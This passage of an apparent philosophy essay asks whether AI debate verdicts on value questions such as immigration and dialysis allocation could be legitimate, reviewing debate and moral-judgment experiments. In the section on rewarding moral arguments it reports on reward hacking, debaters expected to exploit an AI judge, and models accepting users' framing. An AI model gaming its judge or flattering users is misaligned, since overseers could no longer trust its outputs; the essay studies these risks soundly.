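The mechanisms so far all operate before or during a decision. Elizabeth Anderson follows Dewey in treating democracy as a kind of experiment, and she thinks much of its ability to find good policies depends on what happens after the decision. People in different situations notice different problems, and they pool what they know by discussing and voting. They then try out the resulting policy and use protests and later elections to report how it is working.

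Anderson uses community forestry groups in South Asia as a case study. These groups were less able to learn because they suppressed women's participation. If women do most of the gathering in a forest, a group that excludes them makes its rules without using what they know, and later doesn't hear the complaints that would show the rules were failing.

Estlund partly agrees. He thinks we owe dissenters legal protection, and that this protection also lets the public discover and correct its errors over time.

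A simple model shows how much correction can matter. Suppose a procedure picks the better of two policies 60% of the time, and people review the choice every few years. If they have the worse policy, they notice and switch 50% of the time. If they have the better one, they switch by mistake 10% of the time. After one review they have the better policy 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% of the time, after two reviews about 80%, and in the long run about 83%, however accurate the first choice was. A procedure that was right 75% of the time but whose verdicts were final would do better until the second review and worse from then on.

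A single AI debate has no such reviews. Both sides argue from predictions, and the process ends when the judge picks a winner. If the winning debater predicted that admitting more workers would leave families' waiting times unchanged, and those times then double, the debate has no later stage at which anyone could point this out. Training doesn't correct the error either if the judge picks the winner before anyone knows how the policy worked out, because a false prediction that persuades the judge earns the same reward as a true one.

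The obvious remedy is to hold the debate again after a few years, with evidence about how the policy has worked, and to let the people it affects demand a rehearing. Much of Anderson's account could then apply. But the accuracy would come largely from the institutions around the debate, which would have to collect evidence, hear complaints and be able to reverse the first verdict. It would also be wise to change the debaters and the judge, because a model that missed something the first time may well miss it again.

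Feedback is harder to interpret on value questions because, as Peter objects, people with different goals may not agree on what counts as success. A follower of Dewey might reply that there is no fixed standard, and that the test of a policy is whether people are satisfied with its results on reflection. Their satisfaction would then count as feedback. But people can become satisfied with an unfair arrangement because they are used to it, or because someone has persuaded them that nothing better is possible.

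The feedback can also come from the wrong people. Families whom an immigration policy keeps abroad can't vote in the country that excluded them, so its elections may reveal a shortage of workers much sooner than a shortage of visas for relatives. Ordinary democracy has this weakness as much as AI debate does. For some of these families, correction would also come too late, since reversing the policy after ten years can't give a parent back a child's early life. When a verdict would do irreversible harm, the prospect of later correction is a poor substitute for evidence that the verdict is right.

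## Whether AI debate finds right answers on value questions

Even a good explanation of why a procedure should be accurate may be wrong, so epistemic proceduralists also need evidence that the procedure works. Immigration policy has no answer key to score an AI debate against, so any evidence has to be indirect.

### Evidence without an answer key

Most of the evidence comes from questions whose answers people can check. If debate helps judges tell true claims from false ones, it might help them with values too. People on both sides of the immigration dispute could accept this evidence, because scoring a judge on medicine or arithmetic doesn't require deciding how much family life is worth. But for the same reason, the scores don't measure how well the judge weighs family life against other things.

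Researchers could instead test the judge on moral questions where nearly everyone agrees, such as whether it is wrong to hurt a child for fun. A judge that got many of these wrong would be untrustworthy. Getting them right proves little, though, especially for a language model whose training text contains the accepted answers many times. People need a procedure mainly for questions where two things they care about conflict, and they don't agree on those. Nearly everyone can also be wrong, as people in many societies once were about slavery.

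A judge's stability is easier to measure. Researchers ask the same question again with the options reordered or the story reworded, and count how often the verdict changes. Suppose each question has exactly one right answer, which doesn't depend on the wording. Whenever the verdict flips, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, so if a share f of verdicts flip, the average accuracy over both versions is at most 1 − f/2. If 20% flip, average accuracy is at most 90%. Stability doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because a judge that always sided with employers would never flip and could be wrong every time.

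Finally, people might still endorse a verdict after learning more, hearing the best objections and taking time to think. If Viehoff is right that people can check moral judgments only against their own considered views, such endorsement is the closest thing available to a direct test. But people who start from different values may still endorse different verdicts after careful reflection, and a persuasive debater may win lasting endorsement for a bad answer.

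### Debates about facts

The early experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. In 2024 Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and debates between stronger models helped weaker judges answer questions about it. Kenton and colleagues also tried questions without a hidden text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer those questions directly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that both teams found judges less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

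Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on claims about COVID-19, which many people have strong feelings about, unlike the contents of a hidden text. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical masks. The judges were 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics. They gave an answer, spent three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Consultants did the most harm when they argued against a judge who was right, since only 49.3% of those judges kept the correct answer.

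Sceptics and believers each gained about seven points from debate, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes debate can work across a bitter divide. But the debaters could cite scientific papers, and no paper settles how much a family's wait should count against a shortage of nurses. Even on these factual questions, the answer key can be disputed, because experts labelled the claims by checking them against journal articles, and a determined sceptic may not trust the experts.

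*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology, and this time gave the debaters no private documents. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and consultancy again did not help.

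Epistemic proceduralists want to know whether a procedure beats chance, and 57.6% is not far above 50%. It corresponds to 53 right answers from 92 judges, and coin flips would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Pooling these judges with others who read a debate before discussing it in a group gives 61.3%, which is much harder to attribute to luck. Judgments made with at least 85% confidence, a little over a quarter of the total, were right 75% of the time. Confidence would probably be a worse guide on values, where it may reflect only how much someone cares.

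The AI judges in the same study benefited less. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also instructed some AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief. After the debates, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it held a false belief and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it held a true one. Debate seems to have strengthened the belief Claude started with, although Gemini 2.5 Pro, given false beliefs, improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. If debate affects an AI judge's values as it affected Claude's beliefs, the verdict on immigration will depend mostly on the values the judge acquired in training.

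Two models may be more useful cooperating than competing. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models work together to find where they disagreed, examine the evidence, and either converge or isolate the point that divided them. Non-expert AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. On a value question, isolating the dividing point would be useful even if the models never agreed, because citizens would learn whether the dispute was about how long families would wait or about how much the wait mattered.

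### Rewarding good moral arguments

When people can't tell which answer is right, they may still be able to tell which arguments are good. According to Epoch AI, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research built a dataset on this idea. It contains 560 texts that defend positions in fields such as philosophy and decision theory, and 1,461 arguments against them, each rated by at least one expert. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents three such benchmarks for arguments where experiments give no practical feedback.

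*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that a model fine-tuned on the dataset agreed more closely with the experts' ratings of critiques it had not seen, mostly because it got better at telling low-quality critiques apart. A judge that rejects bad arguments would be an improvement, but it doesn't follow that the side with the better arguments has the better answer, or that a system trained to argue well will judge well.

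*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) tests the last of these ideas on 156 dilemmas from four classic novels. To rule out easy compromises, a logic solver checked that a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. A small language model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight answers to each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or care ethics. The same model then compared all 28 pairs of answers in both orders, and training reinforced the answers it judged better argued. This method is simpler than a debate because the model doesn't write rebuttals to competing answers.

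The judge in the tournament judged arguments reasonably well. When it preferred the same human-written argument regardless of which came first, it agreed with human raters 78.5% of the time, and 93.3% of the time where the raters' preference was strongest. So if rewarding good arguments improves moral judgment, it should have had a fair chance to do so in this tournament.

Training made the model more consistent. On ambiguous dilemmas from a separate benchmark, reversing the order of the options had changed the original model's verdict in 14.3% of cases, and afterwards it did so in only 6.6%. By the formula above, this lifts the ceiling on its accuracy from about 93% to about 97%. But its judgment did not improve:

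- Siding with the narrator: when the model heard the same quarrel from each side, it agreed with whoever was telling the story in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% after.
- Accepting the user's framing: it went along with the assumptions in a request for advice 7.5% of the time, up from 5.2%.
- Fables: its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

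The model's writing style did change. It used "must" and "should" more, and hedged, indirect advice fell from 25.5% of replies to 6.2%. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the easiest premise available, which is usually the one in the question. Someone who asked it how to limit the damage done by family reunion might then get a firm, well-argued reply that did not address whether family reunion did any damage.

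The experiment used only one small model, trained once in each configuration. The fables are also an imperfect test of values, since recognising the moral an author intended is different from knowing whether the author was right. Still, the result shows that consistency can improve without better judgment. This was even clearer with prompting, where four chosen examples cut the original model's flips to 2.1% without any training, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases.

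A real debate might have done better, because an opponent has a reason to attack a false premise. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides some support for this in mathematics. It reports that adding debate to training on an AI judge's feedback reduced reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task well. However, accuracy levelled off below that of training on checked answers, and the researchers expect debaters to eventually exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They also warn that on value judgments an AI judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive or flattering arguments from sound ones.

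Carro and colleagues ran debates on moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, and found another gap between good arguments and good answers. When an AI judge compared single arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's earlier view as clearer and more relevant. In whole debates, though, debaters did better when they defended their stated beliefs. Debaters may therefore have some advantage when they argue sincerely, as the researchers hoped, but scoring arguments one at a time would partly cancel it.

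### The same dilemma in other words

The verdict on a value question should not depend on who tells the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested whether models' verdicts do, using 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. Four models judged the original posts and then altered versions. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, reversed 7.5% of the verdicts, about as many as asking again would. Retelling the same events from another point of view changed 24.3%. If each quarrel has one right verdict, the models were right at most about 88% of the time on average across the two tellings.

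The form of the instructions mattered even more. Models gave the same verdict in only 67.6% of cases across structured prompts that differed in details such as whether the explanation came before the verdict. A sentence saying that most friends blamed the narrator made the models more likely to do so too, while a sentence in which the narrator insisted on having done nothing wrong often backfired.

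These models judged alone. In a debate, an opponent could point out that a story was one-sided, which might make verdicts steadier. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) ran more than 30,000 debates on 1,000 dilemmas from the same forum, choosing the ones on which commenters disagreed most. There was no separate judge; the models gave answers and reasons for up to four rounds and stopped as soon as they agreed.

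In one format, the models answered at the same time and then read each other's reasons. The table shows how often each of the three main models changed its first answer.

| Model | Against GPT-4.1 | Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Against Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | – | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.2% | – | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.2% | 33.3% | – |

GPT-4.1 hardly ever changed its verdict, so when it disagreed with another model and the two later agreed, the other model had usually adopted GPT-4.1's verdict. GPT-4.1 also cleared the narrator in 79% to 85% of its first answers, compared with 51% to 56% for Claude and Gemini. Nothing in the experiment suggests that GPT-4.1 kept to its verdicts because they were right.

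The stubbornness disappeared in the second format, in which the models spoke in turn. When Claude answered first and GPT-4.1 second, nearly 90% of the debates ended in agreement in the first round. When GPT-4.1 answered first, only about 40% did. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimate that each earlier answer in a round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of giving the same answer by about nine. The figure was about five for Gemini, and there was almost no effect for Claude.

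A defender of debate could say that these were the most disputed dilemmas on the forum and that some may have no single right answer, in which case changing one's answer would not be a mistake. But then the speaking order decided who took the blame, which is hard to defend as fair.

There is also some evidence that the models were doing more than copying one another. When they began by disagreeing and later agreed, the values they appealed to became 30% to 60% more alike. When they failed to agree, the values converged much less. We would expect this if some of the models changed their answers because the reasons persuaded them, though a model that gives in may also adopt the winner's reasons to explain its new answer.

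Speaking order also matters with a separate judge. Carro and colleagues found that their judge strongly favoured the debater who spoke second. They could avoid this by having both sides write at the same time and showing the judge each exchange in both orders. The judge then picked the same side of a dilemma 84.5% of the time, even though the debaters changed. The researchers think the judge's prior beliefs played a large part, but the better side may instead have tended to win, and the two explanations are difficult to separate without an answer key.

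### Experts as the yardstick

When a question has no answer key, the judgments of experienced people after discussion can serve as a substitute. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a benchmark built this way to test whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. These judgments partly concern values because they involve deciding what is worth doing. Ten researchers scored proposals on their own, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals, and in each pair the same researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence in both scores.

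Before any discussion, a researcher's preference matched that of colleagues outside the pair 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% among strongly confident judgments but 49% across all judgments, so discussion alone did not produce the gain. Discussion seems to have helped people recognise which of their judgments were solid more than it increased agreement overall. That would still be useful on value questions, provided a procedure can leave a question open when nobody is sure.

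On the final 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate that experts would agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the others did no better than chance. Reversing the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Fable 5 scored 48% when it reasoned briefly. It was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing pairs and when scoring proposals one at a time.

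These models read the proposals without a debate about them, and a debate might have improved their scores. A low score also shows only that a model disagrees with the experts, who could be wrong. But if a model can't predict what experienced people would conclude about their own field, we have little reason to trust its conclusions about what an entire country should value. The same method could provide a better test of AI debate. In the experiments on COVID-19 and on science, judges gave their final answer straight after the debate. Researchers could have people with opposing views on value questions read a debate and argue with one another, then ask them a month later whether they endorsed the verdict. If people on both sides moved towards it and stayed there, that would be much stronger evidence than any of the studies so far.

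### Does success on facts carry over?

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) sketched a structured argument, called a safety case, that a system trained through debate would be safe to use. The group, which included Irving, one of debate's developers, left value judgments out of the argument's scope. This doesn't show that debate fails on values, but anyone who wants to use it for them will need a different argument.

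The obvious argument is that many disputes about values are partly disputes about facts. Suppose the choice between the two immigration policies depends on one fact, which is whether admitting more workers would make families wait longer, and on one judgment of value, which is whether such a wait would matter more than the shortage of workers. The judge gets the fact right with probability f and the value judgment right with probability w, independently of each other. The verdict is correct if both are right or if two mistakes cancel out, so its accuracy is

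A = fw + (1 − f)(1 − w).

Rahman and colleagues found that debate raised factual accuracy from about 63% to 70%. For a judge who gets the value judgment right 80% of the time, this gain would raise the verdict's accuracy from 58% to 62%. For a judge who gets it right half the time, the verdict's accuracy would stay at 50%. For a judge who gets it right only 40% of the time, it would fall from 47% to 46%, because someone with the wrong values, such as a judge who cares nothing for family life, can use a better forecast to pick the wrong policy more reliably.

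So debate's success on factual questions carries over to value questions only if the judge's values are already better than chance, and the factual tests can't establish that. Argument may also improve people's values by showing them where their views conflict, but the tournament of moral arguments suggests that becoming more consistent doesn't necessarily make someone a better judge.

Another difficulty is that debate's success on factual questions may depend on a condition that is hard to check for values. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites a finding by Elasky and colleagues (2026) that, when the debaters have no private information, debate helps only if they are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Researchers can check this for a science question, but for the question of how much family life is worth, they would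 have to establish whether AI systems know more about values than the people judging the debate, which is as disputed as anything in the debate. If the AI systems don't know more, debate can still correct the judge's facts and logic, but there is less reason to expect it to correct the judge's values.

There is fairly good evidence that debate helps people sort out disputed facts, including ones they have strong feelings about, and that it does this better than a single AI adviser. People on most sides of a political dispute could accept that evidence. There is no comparable evidence that debate beats chance on the part of a question that facts leave open. There is also no evidence that it does worse than chance, so the studies don't rule out a legitimate AI verdict under Estlund's epistemic proceduralism. But they don't show that debate meets his third condition, and his theory requires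 it to be met in a way that people with any qualified point of view can recognise.

His fourth condition, that no equally acceptable procedure is more accurate, is harder to establish because nobody has compared an AI debate on values with a legislature or a citizens' vote. The nearest comparison is between human and AI judges of the same kind of debate. In the experiments on science and technology, people gained from debates more reliably than AI judges did, and they did best when the researchers combined their answers in small groups and gave more weight to confident members. That raised the groups' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Weighting votes by confidence would be a bad idea on immigration because it would favour the most zealous people. But the results give an epistemic proceduralist more reason to let AI systems argue and people vote than to let an AI judge decide.

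Debate may work better or worse as AI systems get stronger, because they will probably know more that is worth hearing but may also be harder to judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes earlier work on four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Debate succeeded most often at a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the gap grew. Evidence that today's debates help people with facts will therefore need to be checked again as the debaters improve, and so would any future evidence about values.

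## Whether a fair debate can bind people without evidence of accuracy

Without evidence that AI debate beats chance on questions of value, an epistemic proceduralist has no grounds yet for enforcing the immigration verdict. A pure proceduralist can reply that such evidence is unnecessary if the procedure is fair, and that a debate seems fair if it gives both sides equal turns before an impartial judge.

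### The gap that uncertainty leaves

The best argument for this reply comes from work on choosing the values that AI systems act on. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, separate the technical problem of making an AI system follow certain rules from the problem of choosing the rules. If we could prove that a rule was correct, the proof would justify imposing it. But reasonable people disagree about which considerations matter and how much, so we should be uncertain which rules are right. We should also be uncertain whether there is a right answer, whether it is the same for everyone, and how to find it. This leaves what Steingrüber and Baum call a justificatory gap. Democratic approaches are meant to fill it with a political justification, which is that everyone affected had a say.

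People who study health-care rationing have reasoned similarly. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities*, a case study of an effort to manage waiting times, quotes the health policy scholar Chris Ham, who thinks due process is an important justification because "there is no right answer in the priority setting debate". The argument requires only uncertainty about the right answer, which is much easier to defend than Ham's claim that there is none.

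Applied to AI debate, the argument runs:

1. We have to act on some answer.
2. Nobody can prove to everyone concerned which answer is correct.
3. So if anything justifies imposing an answer, it must be something other than such a proof.
4. People can recognise a fair procedure, and accept its verdict, without agreeing on the answer.
5. An AI debate with equal turns is a fair procedure.

Unlike epistemic proceduralism, this argument does not depend on there being a standard of correctness. But the lack of a proof does not show that fairness can take the place of one. Perhaps nothing can, in which case whoever imposes the answer wrongs the people who reject it.

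### What needs justifying

Steingrüber and Baum think that illegitimate coercion is a more pressing worry than illegitimate authority when people choose values for an AI system. A self-driving car that won't exceed a certain speed slows its passenger down without commanding them to do anything. A shopping assistant that won't order meat for moral reasons makes no claim on its user either. The people who chose the rules are doing the coercing, and the AI is only their means. If a government enforces a debate's verdict on immigration, it is likewise the government that has to justify doing so.

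Whether a rule coerces anyone also depends on the alternatives. A supermarket that sells only vegan food doesn't coerce its customers if they can easily shop elsewhere, and neither does an AI shopping assistant if its users can easily switch to another. Steingrüber and Baum point out that we could therefore prevent much coercion by keeping several differently aligned AI systems available, even if experts chose the values of each. This works well for shopping assistants but not for immigration, because a country can't run two immigration policies and let each family abroad choose between them.

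Anyone who defends democratic methods as a way to prevent illegitimate coercion has to show that experts couldn't prevent it equally well. Besides offering a choice of systems, experts could use a decision rule designed for uncertainty about values. Under one such rule, from the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, they would weight each moral view by how likely it is to be right and choose the option with the highest expected value. Suppose an official is 60% confident that admitting workers is the better policy, but thinks that wrongly keeping families apart would be three times as bad as wrongly turning workers away. Choosing workers has an expected loss of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and choosing families has an expected loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the official should choose families. This is a sensible way for one person to act when unsure, but it is less clear that it justifies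 imposing the result on people who would assign different probabilities or stakes.

There is also a tension in the argument for democratic methods, which treats values as very uncertain but assumes that coercion needs a justification. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that we may be more certain of some moral claims than of others. That seems right, but a pure proceduralist who relies on it has to accept that we can get some evidence about a debate's accuracy by checking its results against the moral claims we are confident about.

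Even where coercion needs a justification, Steingrüber and Baum doubt that democratic methods can easily provide one. The rules of any democratic procedure rest on values that some people reject, which is the problem of who says what is fair. They also worry that people who disagree deeply will agree on very little. Everyone might accept that immigration officials shouldn't take bribes, but this doesn't help officials choose between workers and families. If officials go beyond what everyone accepts, they again impose values on people who reject them.

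An AI debate always produces a winner, so it can settle questions beyond the few points everyone accepts. But it does so without requiring anyone to agree with the answer, so its legitimacy depends entirely on whether people have reason to accept the procedure. Steingrüber and Baum also doubt that they do. They say voting, choosing people by lot and deliberation can be democratic if done correctly, but a debating contest, like a knockout bowling tournament, is much less suited to being democratic. They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that the result of a contest depends on how well the contestants perform, not on what the people affected think.

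### Fair to whom?

A debate treats two AI systems fairly if it gives them equal word counts, time and access to evidence. But the verdict binds other people, such as a family hoping to reunite, who get no turn in the debate.

*Procedural Justice* (Solum, 2004), a theory of fairness in civil courts, describes a similar case. A creditor sues you over a debt. You are a competent adult, but the court won't let you take part and appoints a guardian to conduct your case. The guardian is able and makes good decisions. You lose anyway, and you know the court has made a mistake. Solum thinks you would have good reason to deny that the judgment was legitimate. An AI debater that argues for reuniting families is in the guardian's position, except that no court has checked whether it represents the families well.

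Solum concludes that a final and binding judgment, even an accurate one, is legitimate only if the people it binds had a right to take part, directly or through adequate representatives. He imagines a secret court that convicts only guilty people but excludes them from their own trials, and he judges it unfair. People needn't use their right to take part, but what they say must be able to affect the result. A hospital or government that invited comments and then ran a debate without using those comments would not meet this condition.

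A defender of AI debate can point out that legislatures pass laws without giving each person a hearing. Solum agrees, but says that laws are legitimate only if citizens can vote for the people who make them and speak freely about them. The defender might add that lawyers speak for their clients, so giving lawyers equal time in court is fair to the clients too. But clients can usually instruct their lawyers and dismiss them. Training rewards an AI debater for persuading the judge, which encourages it to drop an argument that matters greatly to a family but is unlikely to succeed. Solum thinks people can still have an interest in making such arguments, because they may want to put their dissent on record.

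Some people can't take part, such as people a policy will affect in twenty years. Solum would accept a representative for them if the procedure gives their interests full consideration and lets them challenge the representative where practicable. An AI debater could perhaps fill this role, but someone would still have to be able to replace it.

For these reasons, a pure proceduralist needs fairness before and after the exchange of arguments as well as during it. The people bound by the verdict would need:

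- A say in the question. Peter's fairness conditions already cover how the options arise. Debaters who may choose their own answers can add options, but someone else still decides what they debate.
- A say in the protocol, which includes the number of turns, the evidence allowed and who speaks last. A debate can apply its rules evenly, but that gives nobody a reason to accept the rules.
- A say in the choice of judge. This probably matters most, because the judge does the weighing. Each side could veto some candidates, much as lawyers can reject jurors, but nothing in the debate itself provides for this.
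- A way to appeal. Debates are cheap to repeat, and a transcript helps people to see what went wrong. But a second hearing before the same model is a poor appeal, and someone needs the power to reverse the verdict.

A debate on its own can therefore supply equal treatment of the positions, a record of the arguments and an inexpensive rehearing. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, finds a similar limit in private attempts to imitate courts. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, reviews some of the company's decisions and publishes reasons. Abiri thinks such a body can help legitimate how a company moderates speech, but not the company's power to do so, and concludes that "procedural polish cannot substitute for public authorship". He is writing about perceived legitimacy, but the point also applies to moral legitimacy, because a company can write the protocol, train the judge and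 follow its own rules scrupulously without giving anyone else a say.

A legislature could supply much of what is missing by adopting the protocol in an ordinary law, which citizens could later get repealed. If people had all four kinds of say, a verdict might well bind them without evidence that it was likely to be right about values. But it would then bind them mainly because they controlled the procedure, and the debate would be a way of informing them.

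### A hospital that tried fair process

Kidney dialysis is a good test because some hospitals have to refuse it to most of the people who need it. *Use of the ‘Accountability for Reasonableness’ Approach to Improve Fairness* (Moosa, Maree and colleagues, 2016) describes a public hospital in South Africa's Western Cape that could treat only 100 patients at a time, and later 120. Its earlier selections had favoured patients who were white, employed, married and young. In 2008, with no agreed principle for choosing between patients, the team adopted a fair-process framework called accountability for reasonableness. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* summarises the framework in four conditions: fair-minded people can agree that the reasons for decisions are relevant, the reasons are public, people can appeal, and someone enforces the other three conditions.

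Patients, laypeople, ethicists, lawyers, doctors and managers helped to draft the new guidelines. A committee then sorted patients into those guaranteed treatment, those treated if there was room, and those given only supportive care. Over seven years it assessed 1,101 people and accepted 25.2%. It tried to recruit community representatives, but they found the process daunting and didn't want responsibility for life-or-death decisions. So people may be willing to help write a rule even if they would rather not apply it to individuals. This is encouraging for pure proceduralism, which requires that the people affected have a say in the rules but not that they sit on every committee.

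Under this procedure, race no longer affected the chance of acceptance, but employed patients had nearly five times the odds of unemployed ones, after adjustment for factors such as age and diabetes. Moosa and colleagues count the remaining social inequity as a failure. They had adopted a fair procedure because they lacked an agreed standard for outcomes, but they still, reasonably, judged it partly by who received treatment.

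### An invented case

Suppose a hospital group has 250 dialysis places and 1,000 patients who need one. The group holds an AI debate on whether the places should go to the patients who have waited longest or to those who would gain the most years of life. The judge picks those who would gain the most years, and makes the same choice when the debaters speak in the opposite order.

The group has also tested the system on 200 pairs of patients. A panel of patients, doctors and ethicists had agreed unanimously on who should get a place in 100 of the pairs, and the debate matched the panel in 70 of these. The panel had split over the other 100. The group ran a debate on each of these in both speaking orders, and the verdict changed in 20 of them.

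The debate beats chance on the settled pairs, since coin flips would match the panel in 70 or more of them only about once in 25,000 tries. But a pair is often settled because one patient has waited longer and would also benefit more. Such pairs don't test how well the judge weighs waiting time against benefit, and 30 mistakes on them is a lot.

The disputed pairs do test this, but they have no answer key. If each pair has one right answer, the 20 flips mean the debate's accuracy is at most 90% and could be as low as 10%. We can only guess at the actual figure. It would be 66% if the debate were right about 70% of the other 80 pairs, as it was with the settled ones, and half the time on the 20 that flipped.

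Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that speaking order strongly affects some models, but this is less damning than it may sound, because people are inconsistent too. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) had 404 people choose between imaginary kidney patients in three to five sessions, and repeated six of the pairs. On average, people departed from their own usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. At 20%, two answers from the same person to the same pair would conflict between 20% and 32% of the time, depending on how evenly the inconsistency is spread across people. The invented debate is at least as consistent as that. Unlike people's inconsistency, though, the order effect could be used by a manager who knows about it to decide who gets treated. If the group draws the speaking order at random, a small lottery decides the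 20 pairs instead.

An epistemic proceduralist would say that the group has not shown the verdict to be legitimate. Success on the settled pairs is some evidence of accuracy, but a person with a qualified point of view could reasonably doubt that it carries over to the disputed ones. The group would also need to consider letting the panel decide by majority vote. If patients would accept the panel's vote just as readily, someone has to show that the debate is at least about as accurate as that vote.

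A pure proceduralist would set the 70 matches aside and ask what part the patients had. They had no part in framing the question, writing the protocol or choosing the judge, so the verdict isn't legitimate on this view either. Their absence may also have kept arguments out. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) describes how American officials spent over a decade, from 2003 onwards, revising the rules for allocating donated kidneys. One proposal would have maximised the years of life gained, which favoured younger people. A patient with an inherited kidney disease objected that this would punish people who had looked after their health. Because they had kept their kidneys working for longer, they would be older, and so lower on the list, when they needed a transplant. Two AI debaters might have thought of this objection, but the patient had a particular reason to think of it.

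If the patients did have a full say, a pure proceduralist would accept the verdict however the settled pairs had turned out. This is hard to believe in an extreme case, such as one where the debate had contradicted the panel in 70 settled pairs. Patients who had approved the protocol would surely want to withdraw their approval because the judge kept getting things wrong.

Someone who holds the outcome-only view would compare the debate with what the hospitals do now, and would say the group should use the debate if doctors deciding informally would do worse on the disputed pairs. This view is the most favourable to the debate because it lets the group act on its best guess, even if patients had no say and reasonably doubt it.

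### Drawing names or taking a vote

The group could also draw 250 names at random. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that giving everyone with a claim a chance respects the claims even of those who end up with nothing. Every patient would have a 25% chance of a place, whereas a frail patient might have almost no chance under the expected-benefit rule, as might a newly diagnosed patient under the waiting-time rule. The drawback is that someone who would gain one year of life has the same chance as someone who would gain thirty. The group could give some patients more tickets, but then it would have to return to the original question of how much a year of life or a year of waiting is worth.

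The lottery is awkward for anyone who defends the debate on fairness alone. Nobody hears the patients in this debate, so its defenders can't use the answer pure proceduralists could give to Estlund's coin flip, that people have a claim to be heard. The lottery also needs no evidence of accuracy, and training can't have biased it. The debate's main advantage is that it gives reasons patients can examine and criticise, which has some value but probably not enough to justify binding them.

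A patients' vote does give them a say. Its result would also be much more stable than any one patient's vote. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 patients usually favour waiting time and 400 favour expected benefit, and each has a 20% chance of voting against their usual view. The expected vote for waiting time is 0.8 × 600 + 0.2 × 400 = 560, and the chance that it loses is roughly one in a million.

But a steady result can still be unfair. Patients who have waited for years gain from the waiting-time rule, so the result may depend mostly on how many of them there are. People who will develop kidney failure next year don't get a vote, although the rule will apply to them. Letting the wider public vote would help with both problems, since most people don't know whether they will ever need dialysis.

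The hospital group has options besides a debate or a vote. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgment with participation. They divide the work of choosing rules into identifying the relevant reasons, measuring their strength and putting them together. AI debaters could help with the first task by finding arguments and correcting mistakes about survival rates. Patients and the public could then decide how much weight each reason gets. The group would keep most of the benefits of a debate, and nobody would have to accept an AI judge's values.

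### Advice, a default and a final rule

How much the group has to show depends on how it uses the verdict. It could treat the verdict as advice to the hospitals' board, as a default that patients can appeal, or as a rule with no appeal.

| Use | Epistemic proceduralism requires | Pure proceduralism requires | The outcome-only view requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Some evidence that the debate improves the board's grasp of facts and arguments | A board that answers to the people affected | Better decisions with the advice than without it |
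| Default open to appeal | Evidence that the debate and appeals together beat chance on disputed cases | An appeal that can change the rule as well as individual decisions | Better results than current practice, after appeals |
| Final rule | Evidence, recognisable from all qualified points of view, that the debate beats chance on disputed cases and that no equally acceptable procedure is clearly more accurate | A full say beforehand, which may still not make up for the lack of an appeal | Better results than any alternative, including a rule that people can revise |

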